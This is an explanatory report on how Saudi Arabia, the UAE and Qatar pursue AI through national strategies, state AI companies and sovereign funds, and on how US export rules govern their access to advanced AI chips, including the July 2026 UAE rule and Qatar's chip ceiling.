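# How Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar approach AI safety, certification and frontier AI

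## Three Gulf states and their plans for AI

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar are hereditary monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula whose wealth comes mainly from oil and natural gas. Saudi Arabia has about 35 million inhabitants, the UAE about 11 million and Qatar about 3 million, and in the UAE and Qatar close to nine in ten residents are foreigners. Since 2017 all three have adopted national strategies for artificial intelligence (AI), set up state-backed AI companies and begun to spend energy income on shares in AI firms abroad and on computing equipment at home, though none of them makes AI chips.

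An advanced AI chip, such as Nvidia's GB300, is a processor that developers use in large numbers to train and run AI models. The United States controls the export of these chips. A data centre houses the chips and their power supply and cooling. Engineers measure its size in megawatts of electrical power it can supply to its computers. Gulf plans now run to several gigawatts, each a thousand megawatts. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time.

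A binding rule has the force of law and carries a penalty, while a guideline, charter or voluntary mark has neither, even if it looks official. Certification means that a body formally states that a system, product or organisation meets a given standard, and it may be voluntary or compulsory. Accreditation strictly means recognition that a body is competent to certify others, but some Gulf schemes use the word for certification itself.

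### Why oil and gas states chose AI

Money is the obvious motive. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, calls AI a hedge because, although oil will stay in the energy mix, the income and influence it brings are already starting to shrink. Zalayat (2026), in *We Will Export Data Instead of Oil*, an analysis for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, ties the money to the political order. Gulf rulers collect little tax, pay for generous welfare and employ many citizens in the public sector, and in return citizens accept having no say in government. If energy revenue falls, the rulers will need another source of income to fund this arrangement, and they present AI as that source.

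Zalayat also gives a security motive. For decades the Gulf supplied energy and the United States supplied protection. But when Iran attacked oil facilities in eastern Saudi Arabia in 2019, Washington did not respond, and Gulf rulers concluded that their oil no longer guaranteed American help. Data centres that run the models of Google, OpenAI or Microsoft would give Washington a new reason to defend the Gulf. A weakness of this theory is that the data centres' value to the United States also makes them targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran from February 2026, Iran retaliated against American-operated data centres in the region.

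A less familiar argument concerns labour. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, expects AI to be more clearly beneficial for the Gulf than for most countries, partly because it can take over work from low-skilled expatriates. That is plausible for construction sites and warehouses, but in government offices AI could also displace citizens. The UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* put the share of Emiratis who work in the public sector at around 70%. It also cited an estimate that automation could affect almost 300,000 administrative and government jobs, about 125,000 of them held by Emirati citizens, and proposed retraining in response. Those jobs are one of the main ways the state shares its wealth with citizens, so AI threatens part of the arrangement it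 is supposed to rescue.

Zalayat adds that locally built language models let governments filter sensitive content and spread their own narratives, and that Western firms that depend on Gulf computing will be slower to criticise human rights abuses. This is an outside analyst's interpretation of the governments' motives, not a declared policy.

The three states have unusual resources for these plans. Zalayat estimates that their ruling families control roughly $3.5 trillion in sovereign wealth. Electricity is cheap and exceeds domestic need, desert land is plentiful, and the undersea cables that link Europe, Asia and Africa pass close by. A handful of people can approve in weeks a project that would take years to get through planning elsewhere. Alexander considers this speed the region's decisive advantage, but concedes that relying on a few royals and officials can also lead to unproductive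 projects or sudden policy reversals. NEOM, the Saudi desert megacity whose plans the government scaled back in favour of AI, is an example of both problems. Skilled people remain scarce, all the chips are imported, and summer temperatures near 50°C mean that cooling requires a lot of water as well as power.

The three states' ambitions differ in size. Saudi Arabia wants to be the world's third-largest AI player after the United States and China, according to Zalayat. The UAE started earlier and, according to Soliman, aims to export computing capacity to other regions. Qatar has mostly used foreign companies' AI in its public services and built up cloud computing.

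### The strategies and their targets

The UAE moved first, announcing in October 2017 that it aimed to be among the world's AI leaders by 2031 (OECD policy database, *UAE National Strategy for AI*, 2025). The same year it appointed Omar Sultan Al Olama as the world's first minister of state for AI; Alexander recalls that some people mocked the post as premature. The full strategy has eight objectives, which cover the country's reputation as an AI destination, industry, start-ups, public services, training, research, data and, last, governance and regulation.

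The best-known number in the strategy is AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) of extra economic output, a 26% rise. It assumes that every industry automates as far as the technology of the time allowed, so it is a ceiling rather than a forecast. The drafters compared it with an estimate by the consultancy PwC of AED 353 billion, or 13.6% of GDP, by 2030, but admitted that the similarity was almost a coincidence because the methods had little in common. Rasheed's *UAE puts AI at the core of future economy* reports a later figure for AI's contribution, 20% of GDP by 2031. Checking progress against these percentages in 2026 would require deciding which part of the economy to credit to AI, and there is no agreed way to do that.

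The training goals are firmer. The AI minister promised to give specialist AI skills to a third of the country's science and engineering graduates, about 2,000 students a year, and to train every government leader from director-general upwards. More than 5,000 residents took a basic course in the summer of 2018, and in 2019 Abu Dhabi founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a graduate university. The government has most visibly kept to the plan in public services. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reported an AI adviser for the federal Cabinet in September 2026. In November the Cabinet approved a platform called FedAI (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026) and an AI "concierge" named Mira, which is to transform government services by 2027, according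 to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (Gulf News, 2026).

Saudi Arabia's plan is much easier to mark. It belongs to Vision 2030, the programme that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in 2016 to reduce the kingdom's dependence on oil. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) set out the AI part in October 2020, in SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020), with these goals for 2030:

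- basic data and AI training for about 40% of the workforce
- about 15,000 specialists and 5,000 experts
- about 300 start-ups
- 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) of investment, 30 billion of it foreign
- a place among the top ten countries for open government data and the top 20 for research publications
- "high maturity" of legislation, which nobody can measure without further definition

At the launch, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, also set a target of ranking among the world's top 15 AI nations (Wamda, 2020). This target is not in the strategy's own list, though Oxford Business Group includes it in a later overview of the central targets.

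By one measure, the kingdom has already met that last goal. It ranked 14th in the 2025 Global AI Index, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Emerges as AI Powerhouse under Vision 2030*. However, it beat the target by only one place, and other indexes use different criteria.

People Matters reports that Saudi Arabia had trained more than 11,000 specialists by early 2026, a little over half the combined target of 20,000, with four years to go. But SDAIA's target counted people in the workforce, and some of those trained may not be working as specialists. The literacy goal looks much further off. The national programme, SAMAI, has reached more than a million participants, while the goal of 40% of the workforce would mean at least six million people, since the workforce, including foreigners, is above 15 million. AI use has spread faster than formal training. According to Arab News' *Saudi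 AI tool adoption more than doubles to 45.2%* (2026), the communications regulator found that 45.2% of Saudi internet users used AI tools in 2025, more than double the share the year before. Among people aged 60 to 74, the share was 14.8%.

The investment that SDAIA hoped to attract over a decade would now pay for only one or two gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity, which Alexander estimates costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more per gigawatt. The national AI company plans more than six gigawatts over the next ten years. The kingdom's total data-centre capacity is still only 440 megawatts, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The talent goal has also grown. According to Zalayat, Saudi officials now speak of training 100,000 experts in AI and related fields by 2030.

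The government's own assessment is more positive. Saudi Vision 2030's *Vision 2030 Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that 93% of the programme's 390 measured indicators reached or came near their targets. Of those, 309 (79% of all indicators) reached them outright, and the other 52 got 85% to 99% of the way. But the indicators cover subjects as varied as pilgrim numbers and home ownership, so readers can infer almost nothing about AI from a good average across them.

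Qatar's plan has fewer numerical targets. The Qatar Center for AI drafted a national strategy, which the Ministry of Transport and Communications adopted in 2019. It mostly sets policy directions for education, access to data, employment, business, research and ethics. The Digital Agenda 2030, which the communications ministry launched in 2024, has more concrete targets, including about 26,000 new jobs, but they apply to the digital economy as a whole. Zalayat finds Qatar's AI goals less clearly defined than its neighbours', and the Boston Consulting Group, whose comparison Soliman cites, placed Saudi Arabia and the UAE one rank above Qatar for AI readiness. Funding that came with a new national company at the end of 2025 changed Qatar's course.

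### Who decides, and who regulates

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and both the federal government and the emirates have power over AI. Al Olama is now the federal minister of state for AI, digital economy and remote work. The 2031 strategy gave oversight to a UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council with members from every emirate. The council's main task was to promote AI by finding places where government could use it. International Finance instead names the Emirates Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transactions as the overseer.

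Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds most of the oil, makes the larger decisions about capital. In January 2024 its ruler created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council to set the emirate's policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE's president, chairs the council and also formed the country's leading AI company. Zalayat points out that he oversees both AI development and the security and intelligence services.

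The federal AI minister's office has a similar mix of duties on a smaller scale. It brokers partnerships with foreign firms, supports start-ups and has funded research, including an algorithm that detects tuberculosis in X-rays. The strategy also provides for a "UAI" seal of approval for safe and ethical AI companies, as part of its objective of building the country's reputation. Using the seal to attract businesses gives the government a reason to award it generously.

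There is a reasonable case for keeping the two roles together. According to the strategy, a government that builds and runs AI systems learns how they behave and can spot unintended consequences early, so it can base its rules on worked examples rather than abstract principles. This argument is weaker when a trial goes badly, because the officials who must stop it may be the ones who announced it.

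In Saudi Arabia one body, SDAIA, both promotes and regulates data and AI. Founded in 2019, it reports directly to the top of the state, and the crown prince chairs it. Under its 2020 strategy, SDAIA contains the National Data Management Office, which writes data rules and drives compliance with them, the National Information Center, which hosts the government's data, and the National Center for AI, which develops AI products. One of the strategy's six objectives is to enact "the most welcoming legislation" for data and AI businesses. SDAIA now puts more weight on making rules. Its spokesman, Saeed Al-Shahrani, argued in September 2026 that the kingdom now helps to develop the rules for AI as well as adopting it, as reported in Al-Eqtisadiah's *سدايا* (2026). Two weeks later Elshaeri (2026), in *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*, reported a single national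 approach to AI risk.

The Communications, Space and Technology Commission regulates Saudi telecoms and cloud computing, which gives it power over the companies that run data centres. But it is not a neutral regulator. The communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, chairs its board, and his ministry's annual report presents the growth of data-centre capacity as one of the year's achievements. The crown prince, who outranks them all, chairs the AI authority and the sovereign fund and directly controls the national AI company, so a Saudi official who wanted to rein in that company would have to take the matter to its main backer.

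Qatar's Cabinet set up an Artificial Intelligence Committee in 2021 to carry out the 2019 strategy. The committee works within the communications ministry, which also promotes the digital economy. The National Cyber Security Agency, also created in 2021, enforces the data-protection law and has published guidelines on the secure use of AI. Of the bodies in the three states, it comes closest to being an AI regulator that does not also sell AI, because its mandate is security and it has no growth target.

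### The national companies and their funds

G42 is the UAE's national AI company, formed by Sheikh Tahnoun in Abu Dhabi in 2018. It develops language models, sells AI applications and invests in data centres. Zalayat describes it as semi-governmental.

When the cost of AI exceeded what G42 could raise, the company joined Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, to create the investment firm MGX in 2024. MGX aims for a $100 billion portfolio and has invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. It and G42 own Khazna, which operates most of the UAE's data centres.

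Humain, a state company that the crown prince launched in May 2025, took over the Arabic language model ALLaM from SDAIA and later merged with the AI arm of Aramco, the national oil company. Humain is also modelled on Aramco because, as Zalayat explains, Riyadh wants one company to run AI from end to end, the way Aramco runs oil. Regulator and industry are barely separate, since SDAIA, which writes rules, developed ALLaM itself before passing it to Humain.

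Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. The fund holds stakes across the domestic economy and abroad, and is the crown prince's main way of paying for Vision 2030.

Qatar launched Qai in December 2025 to invest in AI infrastructure at home and abroad. Qai began with a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI deals in 2025 reveal ambitious national strategies* (2025). Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy set a total investment target of the same amount.

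The Qatar Investment Authority, which invests the state's surplus from natural gas, backs Qai, the national AI company. It was investing in AI well before it began running Qai, and its holdings include a stake in xAI.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main strategy** | National Strategy for AI 2031 (vision announced 2017) | National Strategy for Data & AI (2020), under Vision 2030 | National AI Strategy (2019); Digital Agenda 2030 |
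| **Deciding bodies** | Federal AI minister and AI council; Abu Dhabi's AI and Advanced Technology Council | SDAIA, which the crown prince chairs; Communications, Space and Technology Commission | AI Committee in the communications ministry; National Cyber Security Agency |
| **National AI company** | G42 (2018) | Humain (2025) | Qai (2025) |
| **Fund** | MGX, founded by Mubadala and G42 | Public Investment Fund | Qatar Investment Authority |

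## How a Gulf buyer gets permission to import American AI chips

A Gulf company that wants advanced AI chips needs the US government's approval. This is usually an export licence, which is permission from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship a controlled item to a named recipient. As of early December 2026, UAE government agencies and two Emirati companies can receive the chips without a licence. Other Emirati companies and all buyers in Saudi Arabia and Qatar still need one, although Commerce approved chips for Humain in 2025 and promised Qatar up to 300,000 in November 2026.

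### Which chips and which countries

BIS sorts controlled products by code. The relevant codes are 3A090, for chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Each code has a stronger band, ".a", and a weaker one, ".b". Advanced AI chips belong in the ".a" band, according to *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), a client note by the law firm Covington.

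In 2023 BIS based its main threshold on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the ".a" band. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, more than three times the threshold. The GB300's TPP is several times higher still, so the chips that Gulf companies want are clearly in the ".a" band.

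Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but BIS still controls their export under the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A server shipped directly from an Asian factory to Riyadh therefore needs the same permission as one shipped from Texas.

The exporter then checks the destination against BIS's table of country groups. A country can be in several groups at once. Group A:5 is the most favourable. The D groups mark different kinds of concern: D:1 is for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country is also in A:5 or A:6. The three Gulf states came under these controls because they were in D:4, the missile technology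 group. Saudi Arabia and Qatar are still in it, and the UAE was until July 2026.

Whether a buyer needs a licence also depends on where its parent company is based. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence wherever its subsidiary operates, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The Dubai branch of a Chinese cloud company is therefore still subject to the requirement, which covers both bands of chip, according to Holland & Knight's note on the same guidance (2026).

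### From application to shipment

The company that ships the chips normally applies for the licence, so a Gulf buyer depends on its supplier to make the case. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The exporter, usually a chip maker, server maker or cloud company, works out the product's code.
2. It identifies everyone involved: the purchaser, any intermediaries who handle the goods, the "ultimate consignee" who receives them abroad, and the end users. It also traces their parent companies.
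3. It checks whether the shipment needs a licence and, if so, whether a licence exception applies. An exception is a standing permission that an exporter can use without applying, as long as the shipment meets its conditions.
4. If no exception applies, the exporter files an application online with the quantity, the value and the intended use. The buyer supplies the evidence about where the chips will be and who will use them.
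5. BIS reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy departments.
6. If BIS approves, it can attach conditions to the licence.
7. The exporter ships the goods, reports the shipment in the government's Automated Export System and keeps its records for five years.

The form takes an average of 29.7 minutes to complete, BIS estimates in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the final rule that changed the UAE's status in July 2026. It takes longer to persuade Washington that the chips will stay with the buyer and that the sale serves American interests. When a company applies to join the UAE's list of approved recipients, BIS considers US national security and foreign policy, as well as the applicant's ability to comply and its past record.

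For large Gulf orders, the licensing decision has followed a political agreement. G42 and Humain got their approvals in November 2025, six months after President Trump's visit to the region. A Gulf company that meets every compliance requirement may still have to wait for its government to reach a deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also does not always write its own rules. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule of November 2026.

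The conditions on approved sales have concerned security and reporting. Qatar's cover physical access to the chips, remote access over the internet, and know-your-customer checks, in which a data-centre operator verifies who is renting its computing power and for what purpose.

### How the rules changed between 2022 and 2025

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, targeted China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and from 17 November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to ship the chips to the Gulf. In practice this came close to a ban on large orders. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes major exports to the Gulf as prohibited before 2025 because officials feared that the chips would end up in China.

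In October 2024, BIS opened its "validated end-user" programme to data centres, which could prove their physical and cyber security once and then receive chips under a general authorisation instead of individual licences, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. Under the UAE list of 2026, BIS similarly approves the recipient in advance instead of each shipment.

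In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It extended the licence requirement for the strongest chips to every country, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce it.

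Trump visited the Gulf that same week, and during the visit governments and companies signed AI infrastructure agreements worth many billions of dollars, including a US-UAE framework for AI cooperation. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "compute diplomacy" and treats the chip approvals that followed as a regulatory precedent.

The diffusion rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, but BIS enforced the worldwide requirement only for the D groups and for companies with parents in D:5 countries or Macau, which was roughly the 2023 position. This mismatch confused exporters enough that BIS had to issue its May 2026 guidance. BIS formally removed the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting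 GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restores the older licence requirements for the D groups but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

BIS also tightened its rules on remote access to computing power in November. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence, in any country, if they know that a data centre will supply large amounts of computing to companies with Chinese parents. This applies in the UAE even when the recipient is on the approved list.

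### 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced its first big Gulf approvals on 19 November 2025. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says both companies "are receiving approvals to purchase the equivalent of up to 35,000" of Nvidia's GB300s, which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them.

The limit is best read as 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, or 70,000 in total. Commerce's published text omits the word "each", but the plural "approvals" suggests that each company has its own. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported the limit as 35,000 chips each, citing an emailed statement from the department. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported the same the next day, also citing Commerce, and Dow Jones still used the figure this way in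 December 2026.

"Equivalent" means that the limit is on computing power, so a company could buy more chips of a weaker type or fewer of a stronger one. Both approvals also depended on security and reporting requirements that BIS was still discussing with the companies on the day of the announcement.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

The UAE's position changed on 10 July 2026, when BIS issued a final rule with immediate effect and no public comment period. BIS could do this because the law exempts export controls from the usual rule-making procedure. The same exemption would let it reverse the change just as quickly.

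BIS's stated reasons are largely military and commercial. They include the UAE's help during the American campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury) and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, also tied the decision to the UAE's growing part in Washington's Iran strategy. BIS also credits the UAE with a working system of trade controls and keeps an export control officer there. But it cites no audit or figures showing that the system works, and the rule looks at least as much like a reward to an ally as a finding about chip security.

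The rule makes three separate changes, and only the last of them decides who gets AI chips.

BIS first took the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4. This opened licence exceptions for goods that have missile, chemical or biological uses. Before July, for instance, an exporter could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone controlled for missile-technology reasons at an Emirati defence fair. The goods are still controlled, but exporters now have more ways to ship them without an individual licence.

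BIS then added the UAE to A:5, making it the first Arab country in the group (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). Membership normally gives a whole country access to an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers many military, satellite, oil and nuclear-power items. For the UAE, BIS restricted STA to transactions in which the ultimate consignee and every end user are on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations. Even then, the exporter must check that the item, the use and the structure of the deal all qualify, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

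Under the general rules, a country that moves from D:4 to A:5 no longer falls under the chip licence requirement, so the UAE's upgrade alone would have let any buyer there import unlimited AI chips. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only recipients on the list. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* describes this as the same licence requirement as before, preserved by naming the UAE explicitly. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* calls the change a significant easing. Both are right, because the change greatly helps listed companies but leaves unlisted ones in the same position as in 2023 for AI chips.

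Supplement No. 8 puts the approved recipients into three categories. One category is UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, which can receive AI chips without a licence and other goods under STA. BIS excluded state-owned companies, contractors and grant recipients from this category, which is a large exclusion because the state owns so much of the UAE's economy.

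G42 and Core42, its cloud-computing company, can receive AI chips without a licence but cannot use STA. G42's entry also covers G42 Cloud Technology, but BIS did not extend it to G42's subsidiaries in general.

Eight American companies get both privileges: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. For these companies, BIS did include subsidiaries. It added STA so that they could bring in equipment such as thermal cameras to guard their data centres. Anthropic and the smaller American cloud companies are not on the list.

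The investment firm MGX is not on the list either. BIS wrote only that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for shipments of semiconductors and servers to the UAE. Exporters still have to apply, and the stated intention does not bind BIS.

Any other company in the UAE can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS has five more days to tell the applicant. The process is fast and excludes the Defense and Energy departments, which take part in ordinary licence reviews. The decision can cover chips, STA or both.

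The rule does not limit how many chips a listed company may receive, so the 35,000 that Commerce approved for G42 in 2025 no longer caps its purchases. Supplement No. 8 also sets no security or reporting conditions for the chips. BIS can write such conditions into a licence, but a licence-free shipment has no equivalent document. BIS can still remove a company from the list, and the general restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users still apply to approved companies.

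BIS expects the whole rule to save about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork, a tiny sum compared with the value of the chips. A single licence can cover a very large order, so a listed buyer benefits mostly from no longer having to wait for the US government's decision.

The November rule leaves some doubt about whether an unlisted Emirati firm still needs a licence for the strongest chips. In July, BIS tied the UAE's licence requirement for those chips to the worldwide requirement, which it then abolished in November. The requirement for the weaker ".b" chips is not in doubt, because the July text names the UAE directly for them. The firm almost certainly still needs a licence for the strongest chips too, since BIS describes the November licences as coming on top of "the current license requirements", and it would be odd to keep the approved list for weak chips while dropping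 it for strong ones. Still, an exporter should check the amended wording of section 742.6 before shipping.

### Can G42 become an American company?

G42 and Core42 have permission, but if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must go through the advisory-opinion process to keep their status, BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule.

The Federal Register text gives the deadline as 6 April in both the explanation and Supplement No. 8, so that is the date to use. Some lawyers give a different date, such as the 10 April in Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). The two dates may come from different ways of counting, since 6 April is 270 days after the rule took effect and 10 April is nine calendar months after.

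More importantly, the explanation makes the outcome depend on whether the firms become American, whereas under Supplement No. 8 the authorisation expires on 6 April "absent subsequent notice by BIS". A company that became American in March would therefore still want BIS to publish a notice before the deadline. BIS could also extend the approval of a company that had not changed.

BIS did not define "U.S. company", which might mean a company incorporated in the United States, headquartered there, or owned or controlled by Americans. BIS calls the eight American firms in the same rule "U.S.-headquartered", which suggests that moving the head office might be enough, but it does not use that term for G42. The definition matters to Abu Dhabi because moving a registered office is mainly legal work, while giving foreign shareholders control of the country's national AI company would defeat much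 of the purpose of having one.

In July 2026 G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. In September Bloomberg reported that G42 was in exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). Neither report describes an agreed sale. Selling a minority stake to American funds would raise cash but would not obviously make G42 American under any of the three readings.

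Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, said he expected the UAE's higher export status to improve AI security, and he rejected some of the commentary on the decision as inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has an obvious interest, since Core42 is one of only two Emirati firms to benefit.

If G42 missed the deadline, it would lose its automatic approval and have to apply as other Emirati companies do, but that process is supposed to take only 35 days from request to answer. To avoid a gap, G42 would need to file by about 2 March 2027. Exporters could also still apply for individual licences. The rule does not require chips that have already arrived to be returned, but G42 would need to be careful about passing them on, because the licence requirement covers transfers within the UAE as well as imports.

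### Qatar's 300,000, and what Saudi Arabia has

Qatar got its agreement on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where earlier documents had "AI"; an executive order changed the official term. Through 2028, Commerce has agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar:

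- up to 100,000 for Qai
- up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate

Two-thirds of the chips are for American operators. Dow Jones describes the data centres as American-owned, but Commerce describes them as American "operated", so a Qatari company could own the buildings while an American company runs the machines.

Dow Jones's comparison of the announcement with the 2025 approvals exaggerates how much larger Qatar's total is. That total includes chips for American companies and covers about two years, while the 2025 figures of 35,000 were for the national companies alone. Qai's 100,000 chips are a little under three times Humain's 35,000. Even this ratio is approximate, since Commerce measured the earlier approvals in GB300 equivalents and did not specify which "advanced chips" Qatar will get. The UAE, meanwhile, has moved to a system in which its main buyers have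 no published limit.

Saudi Arabia has had no comparable upgrade and remains in D:4. On 1 December 2026, Dow Jones was still citing the November 2025 approval for Humain as the Saudi figure. The US Commerce Department promised in 2025 to keep supporting exports to the kingdom but gave no number or date.

In October 2026 Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts of computing, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A GB300 needs very roughly two kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 84 megawatts could run about 40,000 of them, which is more than the 2025 approval allows. Newer chips that do more work per watt would exceed the approval by more, because it limits computing power. Unless the American customer has its own licence, the plan seems to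 require further permission from Washington.

### Ceilings, licences, orders and deliveries

News reports often describe ceilings, licences, orders and deliveries all as chip "sales", which hides how far along each deal is. A ceiling is the most that Commerce is willing to approve. A licence lets a particular exporter ship a particular quantity to a particular recipient. An order is a contract that the buyer and seller can sign before they have a licence. A delivery means the chips have reached the recipient.

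Qatar's figure of 300,000 chips is a maximum, and Commerce "has agreed to authorize" the exports, so the licences are still to come. Commerce used stronger wording for G42 and Humain in 2025, saying it "has authorized" those exports, but "up to 35,000" was also a maximum and did not oblige anyone to buy or ship anything. Humain's 84 megawatts is at best an order. None of these figures shows that any chips were delivered, and adding them together would count some chips twice and include others that may never exist.

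Deliveries are the hardest stage for outsiders to check. Exporters file each shipment in the Automated Export System, but outsiders cannot look up a company's filings there. To find out how many chips Humain has, they must rely on what Humain and its suppliers disclose, or estimate the number from data centres already in operation.

### An example: 10,000 chips for six buyers

Suppose that in December 2026 an exporter has six orders, each for 10,000 GB300 chips. None of the buyers has a Chinese parent company or plans to rent computing power to a company that has one.

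| Buyer | Licence needed? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UAE ministry | No | Supplement No. 8 covers government agencies |
| G42, Abu Dhabi | No, until 6 April 2027 | Supplement No. 8 lists it by name |
| Private Emirati firm | Yes | Individual licence, unless BIS first adds the firm to the list |
| Humain, Riyadh | Yes | Licence within its 2025 approval, if enough of the 35,000 remains |
| Qai, Doha | Yes | Licence within Qai's ceiling of 100,000 |
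| US cloud company, Doha | Yes | Licence within the ceiling of 200,000 for US-operated data centres |

The ministry's order is the simplest, as long as the ministry receives and uses the chips itself. If it hires an unlisted contractor to take delivery and run the machines, the exporter needs a licence because BIS has not approved that contractor.

G42's corporate structure could create a similar problem. Khazna, the data-centre operator that G42 owns with MGX, is not listed in Supplement No. 8. A shipment probably qualifies if G42 takes delivery and runs the chips in a building that Khazna maintains, but it does not qualify if Khazna is the ultimate consignee.

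The private Emirati firm can have its supplier apply for a licence for this one order, or it can ask BIS for a place on the list. A listed firm can import later batches without applying again. The second route makes more sense for a company that expects to keep buying, but it exposes the firm's whole compliance record to review.

For Humain, 10,000 chips would take up about 29% of the 2025 approval. The exporter must find out how much of it earlier orders have used and whether an existing licence covers this shipment. Qai's order would use a tenth of its ceiling. Commerce has committed to approving chips for Qai, so a refusal is unlikely, but a press release does not authorise the exporter to ship.

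The American cloud company needs a licence to import the chips into Qatar, despite its nationality, because the requirement there depends on the destination. It would not need one for Abu Dhabi if it were among the eight firms on the UAE list, or for its own data centre in Malaysia if the exporter met the reporting requirements. BIS added Malaysia to the licence requirement in November 2026 because of the risk of diversion there, but exempted American-owned recipients. It has not published a similar exemption for Qatar.

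## Preventing chips and technology from being diverted

Diversion means that controlled chips, or remote use of them, reach a party that the US government did not approve. In the Gulf, the main worry is China. A company that runs American chips in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh or Doha may have to guard its buildings, control who logs in, check its customers and report to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The US government has published the general categories of these duties but few of the specific terms. The July 2026 rule sets no security conditions for the UAE's approved companies, so their security now depends in large part on measures they adopted earlier or volunteered.

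### Smuggling, renting, copying and changing sides

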